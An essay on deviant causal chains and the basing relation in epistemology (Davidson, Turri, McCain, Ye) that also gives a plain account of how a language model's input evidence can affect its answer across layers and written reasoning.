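# Deviant causal chains between reasons and beliefs, in people and in neural networks

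## Believing for a reason, and how a reason can cause a belief in the wrong way

People often have more reasons for a belief than the ones that lead them to hold it. Epistemologists call the reason for which a person actually holds a belief its *basis*, and the relation between the two the *basing relation*. On the most widely held view, a reason becomes the basis of a belief by causing it. A well-known difficulty for this view is that a reason can also cause a belief through an accident, an attack of nerves or a fault in the brain, and then it is not the reason for which the person believes. Philosophers call a causal route from a reason to a belief or an action a *deviant causal chain* when it does not make the reason its basis.

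The problem of deviant causal chains became prominent in the philosophy of action, largely through Donald Davidson's work in the 1960s and 1970s. Epistemologists met it again when they gave causal accounts of believing for a reason. It also arises for language models, because researchers can trace how a piece of evidence in a model's input affects its answer, but they then have to decide whether the model based its answer on that evidence.

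### Two jurors with the same evidence

Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* (2010), describes two jurors at the trial of a Mr Mansour. Both have listened closely and have good reason to think him guilty. Miss Knowit concludes from the evidence that he is guilty, while Miss Not concludes it because he looks suspicious. Mansour did commit the crime, so both are right, but only Miss Knowit knows that he is guilty.

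Both jurors have *propositional justification* because the evidence gives each of them good reasons for the belief, whether or not she bases it on them. Only Miss Knowit has *doxastic justification*, which requires holding the belief on the basis of those reasons. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, makes the same distinction by calling a belief like Miss Not's merely "justifiable" and one like Miss Knowit's "justified".

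The difference between the two women matters even though they have the same evidence and reach the same true verdict. Bondy and Pritchard (2018), in *Propositional epistemic luck, epistemic risk, and epistemic justification*, accept that, for people with the same good evidence, a properly based belief is no likelier to be true than an improperly based one. They attribute the difference to a kind of luck that affects the improperly based belief. This luck becomes apparent if we change the facts. If the testimony had cleared Mansour, Miss Knowit would have acquitted him, while Miss Not would still have found his face suspicious. So knowing the basis of a belief tells us something about what the believer would think given other evidence, which we can't learn from the verdict alone.

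A belief based on a good reason may still lack doxastic justification. In the paper, Turri challenges the common assumption that such a basis is enough. He adds the case of Miss Improper, who reasons from the right facts (motive, threats, eyewitnesses, fingerprints) but accepts that they point to guilt only because of a tea-leaf reading. The facts are part of her basis, but she connects them badly to her conclusion, and that problem would remain even if philosophers had a perfect account of basing.

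### The argument that a basis must be a cause

Miss Knowit and Miss Not both have the courtroom evidence, but only Miss Knowit bases her belief on it, and something must explain the difference. Davidson gave the classic answer to the parallel question about actions in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). A man might exercise, want to lose weight, and think exercise will help him do it, yet exercise only to please his doctor. Davidson argued that the man exercises because he wants to lose weight only if that want and that thought cause him to exercise. No one had satisfactorily explained this "because" without appealing to causation.

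Several considerations may each count in favour of the same act, so a list of the good reasons for it does not show which one the person acted on. Blake-Turner calls this the Argument from Normative Overdetermination in *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons* (2022). For example, it is raining, my umbrella goes with my outfit, and it makes a decent walking stick, but I bring it only because it goes with my outfit.

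Blake-Turner extends the argument to belief with the example of Chun, a driver who remembers making a long trip yesterday after filling the tank and on that basis believes that the trip was long. Today Chun sees the fuel gauge at half and judges that this is also evidence of a long trip. On a view that Blake-Turner takes from Kieran Setiya, the gauge reading must now be part of the basis for Chun's belief, because believing something on the basis of a consideration is just believing both and believing that the consideration is evidence for it. But Chun might never connect the reading with the older belief in the way that would make it a further basis. That might be irrational, but it seems possible, and if it is, then the basis of Chun's belief depends on something beyond which beliefs Chun has.

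Turri gives a fuller argument in *Believing For a Reason* (2011), where he complains that epistemologists had treated the causal theory as the default without properly arguing for it. He first claims that reasons make a difference. If someone learns that the eyewitness testimony had no effect on whether, or how strongly, a juror believed the defendant was guilty, he will rightly conclude that the testimony was not her reason. Turri adds that basing is not a brute fact. A master butcher who can judge the weight of a slab of meat by eye as reliably as a scale can has both his own judgement and the scale's reading to go on. If he believes that the slab weighs 25 pounds for only one of these reasons, something must explain why it is that one. Causation explains this, and causes also make a difference. Turri concludes that a basis has to be a cause, since the non-causal theories on offer fail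 to account for both points.

The argument depends on its survey of rival theories, and Turri admits that a non-causal theory nobody has yet thought of might do as well. Blake-Turner names one candidate. Some philosophers explain basing by a disposition, roughly a standing tendency to treat a consideration as a reason, and such a disposition might single out the operative reason even if that reason doesn't cause the belief. In the philosophy of action, Capraru thinks that several non-causal theorists have already met Davidson's challenge. In *Why are people often rational?*, he instead defends the causal view on the ground that it easily explains why people often do what they have reason to do, which would otherwise look like a remarkable coincidence. Much the same could be said of belief, since people's beliefs match their evidence far too often for it to be chance.

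The hardest counterexample to the causal theory is Keith Lehrer's superstitious lawyer. His client has almost certainly committed seven murders, and everyone assumes he committed an eighth. The lawyer trusts the cards, and they indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then finds a complicated argument that proves this, and he sees that it does. But the crimes are so horrifying that the argument alone could never have convinced him, and only his trust in the cards sustains the belief. Lehrer thought the lawyer still knows that his client is innocent, which would mean that the belief is based on the argument even though the argument does not cause it. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing. Robert Audi pointed out that the lawyer would have believed the opposite had the cards come out differently. Korcz replies that we can stipulate that the cards are perfectly reliable and the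 lawyer knows it, and that the argument still seems to be among the bases of his belief. Turri shares Goldman's verdict but admits that he cannot argue for it without begging the question. The causal theory remains disputed for cases like this one. The lawyer's case does not help explain the difference between Miss Knowit and Miss Not, though, and a causal theorist can explain it in one sentence.

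The *causal theory of basing* is the view that a belief is based on a reason when the reason causes or sustains the belief in the right way. A reason can sustain a belief after it has formed, much as a rope holds up a hanging plant, a comparison from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*. The reason can also be one of several contributing causes. Nearly all the difficulty lies in specifying what "in the right way" means.

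### The climber, Sylvia and the birds

Davidson supplied the best-known case in "Freedom to Act" (1973), and Tännsjö quotes it in full in *On deviant causal chains* (2009). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows he could do this by loosening his hold. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. He never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally. Yet his want and belief caused the loosening, and they are the sort that would have explained it if he had done it on purpose.

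In Alvin Plantinga's 1993 example, he suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. This rattles him, so he drops his tea, which scalds his leg, and he comes to believe that his leg hurts. The belief about Sylvia is a cause of the belief about his leg, but nobody would call it his reason for thinking that his leg hurts. A case by John Pollock and Joseph Cruz (1999), which Turri retells, has the same structure. Joe believes that he is late for class, so he speeds up, slips, lands on his back, sees birds in the tree above him, and comes to believe that there are birds in the tree.

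Seeing Sylvia is no evidence that one's leg hurts, and being late is no evidence of birds, so an observer who compared only the contents of the two beliefs would suspect that one was not based on the other. That comparison doesn't help with the climber, because his reason fits what happens perfectly. One can tell that something is wrong only from how the reason caused it. Blake-Turner gives an everyday example. Diana drafts a scathing email that she does not mean to send, thinks how good it would feel to let her correspondents have it, and trembles so much with righteous excitement that her finger clicks "Send". Aidan has the same thought and sends his email for that reason.

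A belief can be caused in a deviant way even by a good reason for holding it. For example, a third juror at Mansour's trial has taken in the same evidence as the others. The fingerprint report horrifies her, and in her panic she becomes convinced that Mansour is guilty, as she would have been of anyone in the dock. The report is excellent evidence of his guilt, and it caused her belief. But it is not the basis of her belief, because what it establishes about Mansour played no part in causing that belief. Such cases are hard because the reason, the belief and the causal connection are all in order when taken separately.

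### Where the route goes wrong

In Sylvia's case and in the birds case, the causal chain from the earlier belief to the later one passes outside the mind, through a falling cup or a slippery path, and returns through the senses. The later belief is well founded because it has its own basis, the pain in the leg or the sight of the birds. The earlier belief only put the person in a position to acquire that basis.

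Strong emotion works differently. It arises in the climber and the third juror without outside intervention, as an intelligible response to what they think. But what follows depends on how fear or excitement happens to affect a hand or a mind, rather than on the thought itself.

In a starker example from Turri, Wilt believes that the lettuce has wilted, and a malfunction in some of his neurons makes this belief directly cause another, that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. No accident, emotion or other mental state comes between the two beliefs. Unlike the man with the scalded leg, who has another basis for his belief, Wilt has no basis for his belief about the Patriots. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wandering thoughts and wishful thinking can also cause beliefs in the wrong way.

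Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* gives a good reason to doubt that, in the case of action, it matters whether the causal chain leaves the body. In one example, a gunman misses his victim, but the shot startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The chain goes wrong outside the gunman, after he has fired. In another, a would-be doctor injects himself with a useless substance to cure his nausea, and handles the needle so clumsily that the pain makes him vomit, which cures him. Everything after the injection happens inside his body, yet the case is obviously of the same type as the one with the pigs. Keil thinks the important question is whether the chain goes wrong before the person has done anything intentionally, as with the climber, or only afterwards, as with the gunman, who at least meant to shoot.

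Keil also points out that nothing in nature marks a causal chain as deviant, which bears on any attempt to detect deviance by inspecting the mechanism. Every link in the climber's case, from thought to nerves to muscle, obeys the same laws as any other process in a body. He compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine, which are effects like any others and count as side effects because nobody wanted them. Likewise, a chain can be deviant only by comparison with some standard, and the dispute is over what that standard is.

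Causal accounts of other things have the same gap. To murder someone is to cause a death in the right way, and to see a scene is to have an experience that the scene causes in the right way. Philosophers have imagined a scene that happens to cause a hallucination of that very scene, so that the person's experience matches the scene but the person does not see it. Davidson came to doubt that anyone could fill the gap. In *Intending* (1978), he wrote that when he worked out the causal theory, he had believed that one could define "the right way" without circularity. Keil defends Davidson's later pessimism. Others have proposed tests, some based on the shape of the causal route and some on whether the thinker takes the reason to support the belief.

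### Four faults that are easy to confuse

Deviance is one of several things that can go wrong between a person's reasons and her beliefs, and anyone who treats them all as the same fault will look for the wrong evidence.

A person can have a good reason for a belief without that reason causing the belief. Miss Not knows the trial evidence, but it plays no part in her verdict. Without the evidence, she would believe exactly what she believes now, with the same confidence. A reason can be shown to be idle by removing it and finding that the belief doesn't change.

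The same test does not expose a deviant route. Without the fingerprint report, the panicking juror would lose her conviction, just as Miss Knowit might lose hers if the rest of the evidence were thin. Showing that a reason made a difference therefore establishes that it was not idle, but not whether it caused the belief in a deviant way.

A belief can also be based on a bad reason in the normal way. Turri imagines a juror who ignores an excellent case and believes the defendant guilty because a coin came up heads. She believes it for that reason, and given her misplaced trust in coins, the toss caused her belief in the way her reasons normally do. The fault is in the reason. Miss Not shows that this fault can accompany idleness, since only her bad reason causes her belief and her good reasons play no part. The two faults are separate, because someone with no good evidence could also trust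 the coin.

Finally, a believer may be wrong about her own basis. Korcz gives the example of Wiley, who has read so many books and seen so many films about roadrunners that his mind is full of images of them. Driving in the desert, he sees a blur cross the road. He knows that a small blur in this desert is probably a roadrunner, and on that basis he comes to know that he saw one. Asked how he knows, he describes a clear view of the bird that he never had. His belief is well founded, but his account of its basis is false. Such a mistake can also make a belief seem better founded than it is, as when someone who believes out of prejudice sincerely cites the evidence. Davidson allowed for such mistakes, in a passage that Speaks (2004) reproduces in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*. He thought they were rare and that people usually know their reasons without needing evidence about themselves.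 Even if he was right about how rare they are, a person's account of her basis is testimony about the causal route from reason to belief, and it can be mistaken even when that route is sound.

### The parts of a language model

To ask the same questions about a language model, we need to know roughly how evidence in its input can affect its answer. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are set by training, mostly on text. Software splits the input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each one into a long list of numbers.

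The network then transforms these lists in a series of *layers*, often several dozen. Each position in the text has its own list, and each layer updates it in two ways. An operation called attention brings in information from other positions, normally earlier ones, and a second operation processes each position separately. The numbers the network computes between input and output are its *internal states*. A pattern in those numbers that carries a given content, such as that the fingerprints match, is a *representation* of that content.

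Suppose someone gives a model a summary of Mansour's trial and asks for a one-word verdict. The sentence about the fingerprints first affects the internal states at its own positions. Through attention, later layers can carry information from there to the last position in the text, where the network's final step assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. The word "guilty" might receive 90 per cent. The whole computation from input to probabilities is *one pass* through the network. If the model answers immediately, all the steps between the fingerprint sentence and the verdict happen in its internal states, and none appear as text.

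A longer answer takes many passes. Software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Only the text carries over between passes, apart from stored internal states for the earlier tokens, which just save the network from recomputing them. Developers now train many models to write step-by-step text, called *written reasoning* or chain of thought, before they answer. The sentence about the fingerprints may lead the model to write that the prints place Mansour's hand on the weapon, and this written step is then part of the input when later passes compute the verdict. The original summary is still in the input too, so attention can carry information from it to the verdict without going through the written steps.

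## Judging a route by its shape: is it direct, internal, sensitive or habitual?

A piece of evidence can affect a language model's answer or a juror's verdict by more than one route. Knowing the routes does not tell us which of them make the evidence a basis for the answer or verdict. For people, many philosophers have tried to settle this by looking at features of the route itself. They have asked whether it stays inside the mind, whether it is direct, whether the belief varies with the content of the reason, and whether the route belongs to the person's habits of thought. All four tests give the right result for Sylvia and the scalded leg, so choosing between them requires harder cases.

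### Staying inside the mind

In Plantinga's example, the route from reason to belief leaves the mind and returns through the senses. One could rule out such routes by requiring every step between a reason and a belief to take place within the believer's cognitive system. Ye, in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, credits this suggestion to a 2000 paper by Korcz. The requirement gives the right result for Sylvia, and for Joe and the birds.

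A route can be deviant without leaving the head, as in the cases of the panicking juror and of Wilt, with his faulty neurons. So staying inside the mind is at most one necessary condition among others.

Ye doubts that a route must stay inside the believer's cognitive system. Suppose I believe "p and q" and infer "p" from it. The first belief is surely my basis for the second, but some neurons fire between the two, and Ye counts such purely physical events as outside my cognitive system. A defender of the condition could reply that the firing of neurons is how a brain gets from one thought to the next, so it hardly counts as a detour, and that the condition could apply only to steps at the level of thoughts, experiences and feelings.

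Someone adds up a long column of expenses on paper and comes to believe that the trip cost £4,312. Her figures affect her belief through a pencil, some marks and her eyes, but they are still her basis for it, even if she also relies on seeing the total at the bottom of the page. So a route can leave the mind and return without being deviant. Unlike the spilled tea, which preserves nothing of the thought about Sylvia, the pencil marks preserve the figures.

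### McCain's direct causes

McCain (2011), in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, looks at the number of steps in a route rather than where they take place. He relies on James Woodward's theory of causation, on which X causes Y if changing X would be a way of changing Y. The change has to be an *intervention*, meaning that it sets X regardless of X's usual causes and affects Y only through X.

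McCain uses two notions from this theory and explains them with an example of a fire. Agent Smith plants an incendiary device in a room full of oxygen. The device malfunctions, but a short circuit in the wiring makes a spark, which starts a fire. X is a *direct cause* of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y while we hold all the other variables fixed at some values. The device is a direct cause of the fire because, in a room with oxygen but no spark, switching it on or off would change whether there was a fire. The short circuit is not a direct cause because, once we fix whether there is a spark, it makes no difference to the fire.

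An *actual cause* is one that made a difference on this occasion. Roughly, X is an actual cause of Y if changing X from its actual value would change Y when we hold the direct causes off the path from X to Y at values that would have left Y the same had X kept its actual value. The short circuit is an actual cause of the fire, and the device is not.

With these notions, McCain says when a person's belief that p is based on a set of reasons R in the way that doxastic justification requires. R must be a set of mental states that justifies p, and at the time in question:

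1. each reason in R is a direct cause of the belief;
2. each reason in R is an actual cause of the belief;
3. R is enough by itself, so that if interventions switched off every other direct cause of the belief and left R as it is, the person would still believe that p.

In the Sylvia case, the variables are the man's belief that he sees her, his being rattled, the pain from the scald, and his belief that his leg hurts. If we hold the pain fixed and remove the belief about Sylvia, he still believes just as firmly that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia is therefore not a direct cause, so it is not a basis. It is an actual cause, since without it he would have kept hold of his tea. The pain is both a direct and an actual cause, and since there is no other direct cause, it is enough by itself. The test therefore correctly counts his belief that his leg hurts as based on the pain.

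Unlike a requirement that the route stay inside the mind, McCain's account also works for deviant routes that are entirely mental. In one of his cases, Sally has good reasons for believing that p. They set her thinking about how much she likes butterflies, and this thought makes her believe that p. Her reasons do not directly cause the belief, and they are not enough by themselves, because she would not believe it without the thought about butterflies. The same is true of the panicking juror, who would still be convinced if she felt the same panic without the fingerprint report.

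The account also corrects the simplest test for an idle reason, which is to remove the reason and see whether the belief survives. Suppose Sally has a good reason to believe that p but also badly wants p to be true, and either would be enough to make her believe it. Without the reason she would still believe p out of wishful thinking, so the reason looks idle. But switching off the wishful thinking makes no difference while she has her reason, so McCain's definition allows us to switch it off first. If we then remove the reason, she stops believing p. Her reason is therefore an actual cause, and it is enough by itself, so her belief is based on it despite the wish. McCain thinks this matters because dubious influences probably affect a large share of ordinary people's beliefs.

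A drawback of McCain's account is that basing is no longer transitive across a chain of reasoning. Sally believes that p and that if p then q, and she infers that q. She also believes that if q then t, so she infers that t. If we hold fixed her belief that q and take away her belief that p, she still believes that t. On McCain's account, then, her belief that t is not based on her belief that p. Similarly, if a detective infers from mud on the carpet that someone came in from the garden, and therefore suspects the gardener, the suspicion would not be based on the mud on this account.

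McCain accepts this and argues that it does no harm. Sally's belief that t is justified only if the beliefs on which it is based are justified. One of these is her belief that q, which is based on her belief that p, so her belief that t depends on her belief that p for its justification without being based on it. This reply rescues the justification but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it fits less well with what we ordinarily mean by a person's reasons, since anyone asked why the detective suspects the gardener would mention the mud. The reply also makes a belief's basis depend on how finely we divide a train of thought. If Miss Knowit moves straight from the fingerprint report to her verdict, the report is part of her basis, but if she pauses to think that Mansour must have held the weapon, it may no longer be.

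Turri considered repairing this kind of account by allowing a chain of mental states in which each is the proximate mental cause of the next. That would readmit the mud case, but it would also readmit the case of Sally's butterflies, because each state in the chain from her reasons through the butterflies to her belief is a mental cause of the next. Turri's own objection is that Wilt also passes this test, since nothing mental comes between his two beliefs.

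Wilt's case is a difficulty for McCain too. McCain's general account of basing, as distinct from his account of basing on good reasons, counts any direct and actual cause of a belief as a basis for it, so the wilted lettuce is Wilt's basis for his belief about the Patriots. McCain can add that Wilt's belief is unjustified, because the lettuce is no evidence about football. That reply does not cover cases where a glitch links a belief to one that supports it. McCain describes someone whose reasons produce a belief by way of an odd neural pathway, through a brain state that corresponds to no mental state. He says that her belief is based on her reasons, because it does not matter how the brain realises the connection. Ye classes as deviant a case in which a man believes that all humans are mortal, does not see what this has to do with him, and comes to believe that he is mortal through a glitch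 in his brain.

McCain leaves open whether the woman with the odd pathway sees that her reasons support her belief, so he and Ye may not be disagreeing about the same case. McCain could also agree with Ye by applying a point he makes elsewhere. Some philosophers think that a person who infers q from p and "if p then q" must recognise that this is a good way to reason, and McCain allows us to count that recognition among her reasons. If the recognition then plays no part in causing her belief, the belief isn't based on her reasons. This would exclude the man with the glitch because he fails to see a connection, regardless of how direct the route is.

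Theorists of action have run into the same difficulty, that a route can be the wrong kind however short it is. Dorothy Mitchell held that when an intention and a movement occur almost together, there is no time for anything to go wrong in between. As Magill recounts in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, John Bishop replied that even such an intention might, at the last minute, make someone's body do involuntarily exactly what he intended.

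### A belief that varies with the content of the reason

If the woman with the expenses had written down a different figure, she would have reached a correspondingly different total. In 1979, Christopher Peacocke made this kind of dependence, which he called differential explanation, central to an account of intentional action. In the version that *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* discusses, a movement must be sensitive to the content of the intention that causes it. Davidson's climber fails this test because his nerves would have loosened his grip in the same way even if he had thought of letting go slowly or with one hand, whereas someone who lets go on purpose does it in the way he has in mind.

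Applied to belief, the condition is that a belief is based on a reason only if differences in the reason's content would have led to corresponding differences in the belief. If Plantinga had seen Sylvia at the window rather than in the doorway, or had seen her sister and been just as rattled, he would still have come to believe that his leg hurt. What he saw does make some difference, since the sight of the postman might not have made him spill his tea. So the condition has to require that a range of different contents would have led to a range of different beliefs that fit them, not just that some change in the reason would have changed the belief. How closely they must fit is a matter of degree, and the condition sets no threshold. The panicking juror would fail any demanding version, because a smudged partial print would have convinced her as completely as a perfect set.

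In the hardest case, which comes from Peacocke himself, a neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention directly from her brain and then stimulates the nerves to her muscles, so that her body moves exactly as she intended. If she had intended a different movement, the neurophysiologist would have produced that one instead. The movement is fully sensitive to her intention, but Peacocke denies that it is her action, because an agent must originate what she does. To exclude the case, he added that the causal chain "should not run through the intentions of another person".

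*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* objects that this addition is arbitrary, and that a movement can still be a person's own action when another person's intentions help cause it. Bishop imagined an assistant who holds the wires that connect some of a patient's nerves. The patient's intention causes her movement partly through what the assistant intentionally does, but she still moves her own body.

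Bishop tried to separate the two cases by looking at *feedback*, the information about a movement in progress that allows someone to control it. When the assistant holds the wires, the feedback returns to the patient, whereas in Peacocke's case it goes to the neurophysiologist. Bishop therefore required that any feedback that reaches someone's central mental processes must reach the agent's. But the neurophysiologist could pass the signal on to the patient. Both of them would then receive it, and the requirement would no longer separate the cases. Another problem is that a patient can meet Bishop's conditions by accident, if she tries to guide her hand using mirrors and fake images and happens to move it as she intends.

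The same case is easy to construct for belief. A surgeon monitors the evidence a juror has taken in, works out what it supports, and produces that belief in the juror's brain. If the testimony had cleared Mansour, the surgeon would have made her believe him innocent. The juror's verdict follows her evidence perfectly, perhaps better than Miss Knowit's does, but the surgeon has done all the reasoning. An assistant who merely held together a severed connection in the juror's brain would do none of the reasoning, and the evidence would still be the basis for the juror's belief. Sensitivity cannot distinguish the two cases, because it concerns only which beliefs go with which evidence, and that is the same in both.

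Magill looks instead at how the helper affects the agent's own pattern of response. On his view, actions come from a mechanism that responds to a person's attitudes in ways shaped by her training and habits. If a neuroscientist makes that mechanism respond as it would not have responded by itself, he cuts the behaviour off from her character, and Magill thinks the result is at best "quasi-acting". If the neuroscientist reproduces exactly what would have happened anyway, her training still has its usual effect through him, so the behaviour stays connected to her character. Whether or not this settles the surgeon's case, it suggests that what matters is whether the route belongs to the person, and one natural way for it to belong to her is by being habitual.

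### Turri and habits of thought

Turri starts from a difference that he thinks everyone recognises. When a glass falls from a table and breaks because it is fragile, the breaking *manifests* its fragility. If Turri catches a falling carafe because it is fragile, the carafe survives because of its fragility, but its survival doesn't manifest that fragility. Likewise, a microwave oven manifests its power to boil water when its microwaves boil a cup of water, but not when a badly insulated wire catches fire and the flames boil the water.

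A *cognitive trait*, in Turri's sense, is a disposition or habit of forming or sustaining beliefs and similar attitudes in certain circumstances. People habitually take experience at face value, trust what others tell them, and infer q from p and "if p then q" (modus ponens). Many also have the bad habit of inferring "not q" from "not p" and "if p then q". Some habits come with a craft, as when a shepherd judges from the look of the sky that a storm is brewing, though he may be able to identify that look only by pointing to it. On Turri's account, a reason is among your reasons for believing something if and only if its causing your belief manifests at least some of your cognitive traits.

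The Sylvia case does involve one of the man's traits, because he habitually believes that he is in pain when he feels pain, but this trait accounts only for the last step. Turri requires that the reason's causing the belief manifest a trait, so a trait involved in only one step is not enough. If a ballplayer's spectacular catch inspires a spectator to train until he can make one like it, the spectator's catch does not manifest the ballplayer's athleticism. Since the man has no habit of taking Sylvia's presence as a sign that he is in pain, seeing her is not his reason for believing that his leg hurts. Turri's requirement also rules out Wilt's case, because a random malfunction is not a habit. Long chains of reasoning present no obvious difficulty, since two modus ponens inferences in a row can manifest the habit as well as one can.

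Ye's counterexample is a variation on the birds. Joe believes that he is late for class, which causes him to run, which causes him to believe that he is running. This is not accidental, because Joe always runs when he thinks he is late, and he always believes that he is running when he is. He therefore has a settled habit of believing that he is running when he believes that he is late. But his belief that he is late is not his reason for believing that he is running. He believes that he is running because he can feel and see himself run.

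Ye anticipates the reply that this habit is not a cognitive one, because it passes through Joe's legs. Ye answers that purely physical events in the brain also intervene in normal reasoning, so the reply would exclude too much. This answer is not very convincing, because running, unlike the firing of Joe's neurons, is a separate event that he has to perceive. But the reply still fails as it stands, because in the example of the expenses on paper, the route runs through the woman's hand and eyes, and her figures are still the basis for her belief.

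Turri has a better answer available. When he discusses Sylvia, he describes the missing habit as one of *trusting* that her presence indicates pain, and he adds that if the man did trust in such a strange connection, his belief plausibly would be based on seeing her. Joe regularly has one belief after the other, but he does not treat his lateness as a sign that he is running. If a cognitive trait has to be a habit of treating one thing as a sign of another, Joe is no counterexample. But then the account depends on what Joe treats as evidence for what, and the regularity of the route matters much less. *What the tortoise should do* (2024) presents this tension as a dilemma for theories of basing generally, in which an appeal to a neutral process misses that basing is a first-personal activity sensitive to content, and an appeal to principles linking reasons to beliefs makes basing too intellectual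 and threatens a regress.

Defective dispositions such as forgetfulness cause another problem. According to Ye, Patrick Bondy raised a counterexample in 2016 in which someone manifests such a disposition. In a case of this kind, a forgetful man might hear that his sister is not coming to dinner, forget the "not" by evening, and believe that she is coming. What he heard caused his belief through a lasting trait of his mind, but it is not his reason for the belief.

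Turri could reply that forgetfulness is a tendency to lose beliefs, while his traits are tendencies to form or sustain them. But this doesn't help with the panicking juror if horror always makes her certain of a defendant's guilt. She then has a stable habit of forming beliefs in certain circumstances, and when the fingerprint report causes her belief, that manifests the habit. Yet the report is no more the basis of her belief than it was the first time she panicked. Turri also can't require the traits to be good ones, because people believe things for bad reasons. His account covers those beliefs only if habits of fallacious reasoning count as cognitive traits.

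### The zapped vase

Even if we could list the right traits, we would still need to know what it is to manifest one. Blake-Turner illustrates this with an example from Ernest Sosa. Someone drops a fragile vase, and at the moment it hits the floor, a demon who hates it when fragile things hit hard surfaces destroys it with a ray. The vase shatters when dropped, and it shatters because it is fragile, since the demon would have ignored anything sturdier. But it does not manifest its fragility. A natural answer to why not is that its fragility did not cause the shattering in the right way, but the appeal to dispositions was meant to explain what "in the right way" means. Blake-Turner cites Michael Della Rocca for concerns of this sort.

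Blake-Turner lists three compatible replies. First, a theorist can point to the particular disposition that basing involves, which on the version Blake-Turner considers is a disposition to treat a consideration as a reason. Philosophers dispute whether basing involves this disposition at all, which suggests that we can understand what it is to manifest it without first understanding basing. Second, a theorist can take manifestation in general as basic and explain only the particular disposition. Third, manifestation is much broader than basing, so it is progress to show that deviant chains from reasons to beliefs belong with deviant cases involving microwaves and vases. John Hyman has made this point about intentional action.

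Turri takes manifestation as basic. He argues that we can easily sort the ordinary cases without a definition, and that we learn something by relating basing to causation and dispositions. Bondy and Carter, in *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon*, agree that we have a fairly good intuitive grasp of the idea. The alternative they see for a causal theorist is to stipulate that the chain must not be deviant. They call this "quite unsatisfactory" and compare it to explaining knowledge as belief that is non-accidentally true.

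These replies answer the charge that the dispositional account is empty, but they help less with doubtful cases. We can tell that the burning microwave is not working properly because we know what microwaves are for and how they normally heat things. Turri suggests extending his account to any system whose performance we can evaluate. A system produces a result of a certain type non-deviantly when doing so manifests the features that enable it to produce such results in a normal environment. If a fire in a coffee machine happens to boil the water and a perfect pot of coffee results, the machine deserves no credit. This works well for a machine whose design we know, but we have no intuition to consult when we don't know which features enable the system to produce its results or what a normal environment would be.

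Blake-Turner's description of the particular disposition is more useful here because parts of it can be checked. Someone who treats a consideration as a reason will tend to cite it when asked, and to give up what she based on it if she finds that it is false or doesn't support her conclusion. The man with the scalded leg would not cite Sylvia, and if he learned that the woman was a stranger, his leg would hurt just as much and he would not doubt that it did. If Joe learned that his class had been cancelled, he would have no reason to doubt that he had been running. So requiring this disposition gives the right result in Joe's case, while requiring only a habit does not.

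### Whether the reason still has to be a cause

Mantel (2017), in *Dispositionen*, considers adding to the causal theory the condition that a belief must manifest a cognitive disposition to form similar beliefs in similar mental states. Mantel argues that this condition excludes deviant chains, but that once we accept it, everything favours dropping the requirement that the reason cause the belief. If a disposition can single out the operative reason, as Blake-Turner suggests it might, it can do what Davidson used causation to do.

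A purely dispositional account also has trouble with the cases in this section. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes a rough version, on which a belief is based on a reason just in case the person is disposed to revise or abandon the belief if she loses the reason. Plantinga would keep his belief about his leg if he lost his belief about Sylvia, so the account correctly implies that the first is not based on the second. But Sally, who also wants p to be true, would keep her belief if she lost her reason. The account therefore implies that her belief is not based on that reason, though McCain had a good case for saying that it is. The panicking juror might well calm down and lose her conviction if she learned that the laboratory had invented the report. If so, her belief counts as based on the report. Leaving out the cause does not get rid of deviance, because we still have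 to explain why she is disposed to change her mind.

Turri's account is also less vulnerable to Mantel's argument than the condition Mantel discusses. In that condition, the belief manifests the disposition, whereas for Turri the reason's causing the belief manifests it, so without a cause, nothing would manifest the disposition. But if Mantel is right that a belief can be based on a reason that didn't cause it, then tracing what produced a belief is the wrong way to find its basis, and one would instead have to find out what the person is disposed to believe in other circumstances.

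## Judging a route by why it runs: does the thinker take the reason to support the belief?

Joe, who is late and running, doesn't take his first belief to support his second, and neither does the man whose glitch makes him believe that he is mortal. Ye thinks this is what makes both routes deviant. She thinks nothing in a route itself could show that it is deviant, because a glitch can involve the same kinds of brain events as ordinary reasoning. On her view, whether a route is deviant depends on why the reason has its effect.

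### The cause of a causing

When someone hears witness after witness place Jack at the scene of a murder, and concludes that he did it, the testimony causes her belief. It does so because she takes it to support that conclusion. Had she not, it would have left her opinion where it was. Ye generalises from ordinary cases like this one. A person believes something on the basis of a reason just in case:

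1. the reason causes the belief;
2. the person takes the reason to support the belief;
3. this taking causes the reason to cause the belief.

A thinker *takes* a reason to support a belief when they treat it as supporting that belief, either by also believing that it does or in some weaker way.

When one thing causes another, that causing can itself have a cause. It can also be a cause, as in evolutionary explanations, where the fact that hearts make blood circulate is a cause of human beings still having hearts. Ye clarifies the idea with a distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske. When someone presses a mouse button and the cursor moves, the press is the *triggering cause*, which sets off the movement. The engineers' work is the *structuring cause*, which arranged the machine so that a press would have that effect. In the murder case, the testimony triggers the belief, and the taking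 has arranged the hearer's mind so that the testimony can trigger it.

The thinker need not take the reason to support the belief from the start. Someone who infers B from A, and then C from B, may see how A bears on C only at the second step, and that is early enough. So the mud on the carpet can be part of the detective's basis for suspecting the gardener, although McCain's requirement of a direct cause rules this out. On this theory, Joe, the man with the glitch and the man with the scalded leg do not base their second belief on their first, because none of them takes the first to support the second.

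### One more cause is not enough

On a simpler theory, without the third step, the reason and the thinker's taking it to support the belief together cause the belief. Ye calls this Joint Causation and notes that it is close to Paul Moser's 1989 account. For Moser, a belief is based on a reason when the reason, together with the person's associating it with the belief, sustains the belief in a nondeviant way.

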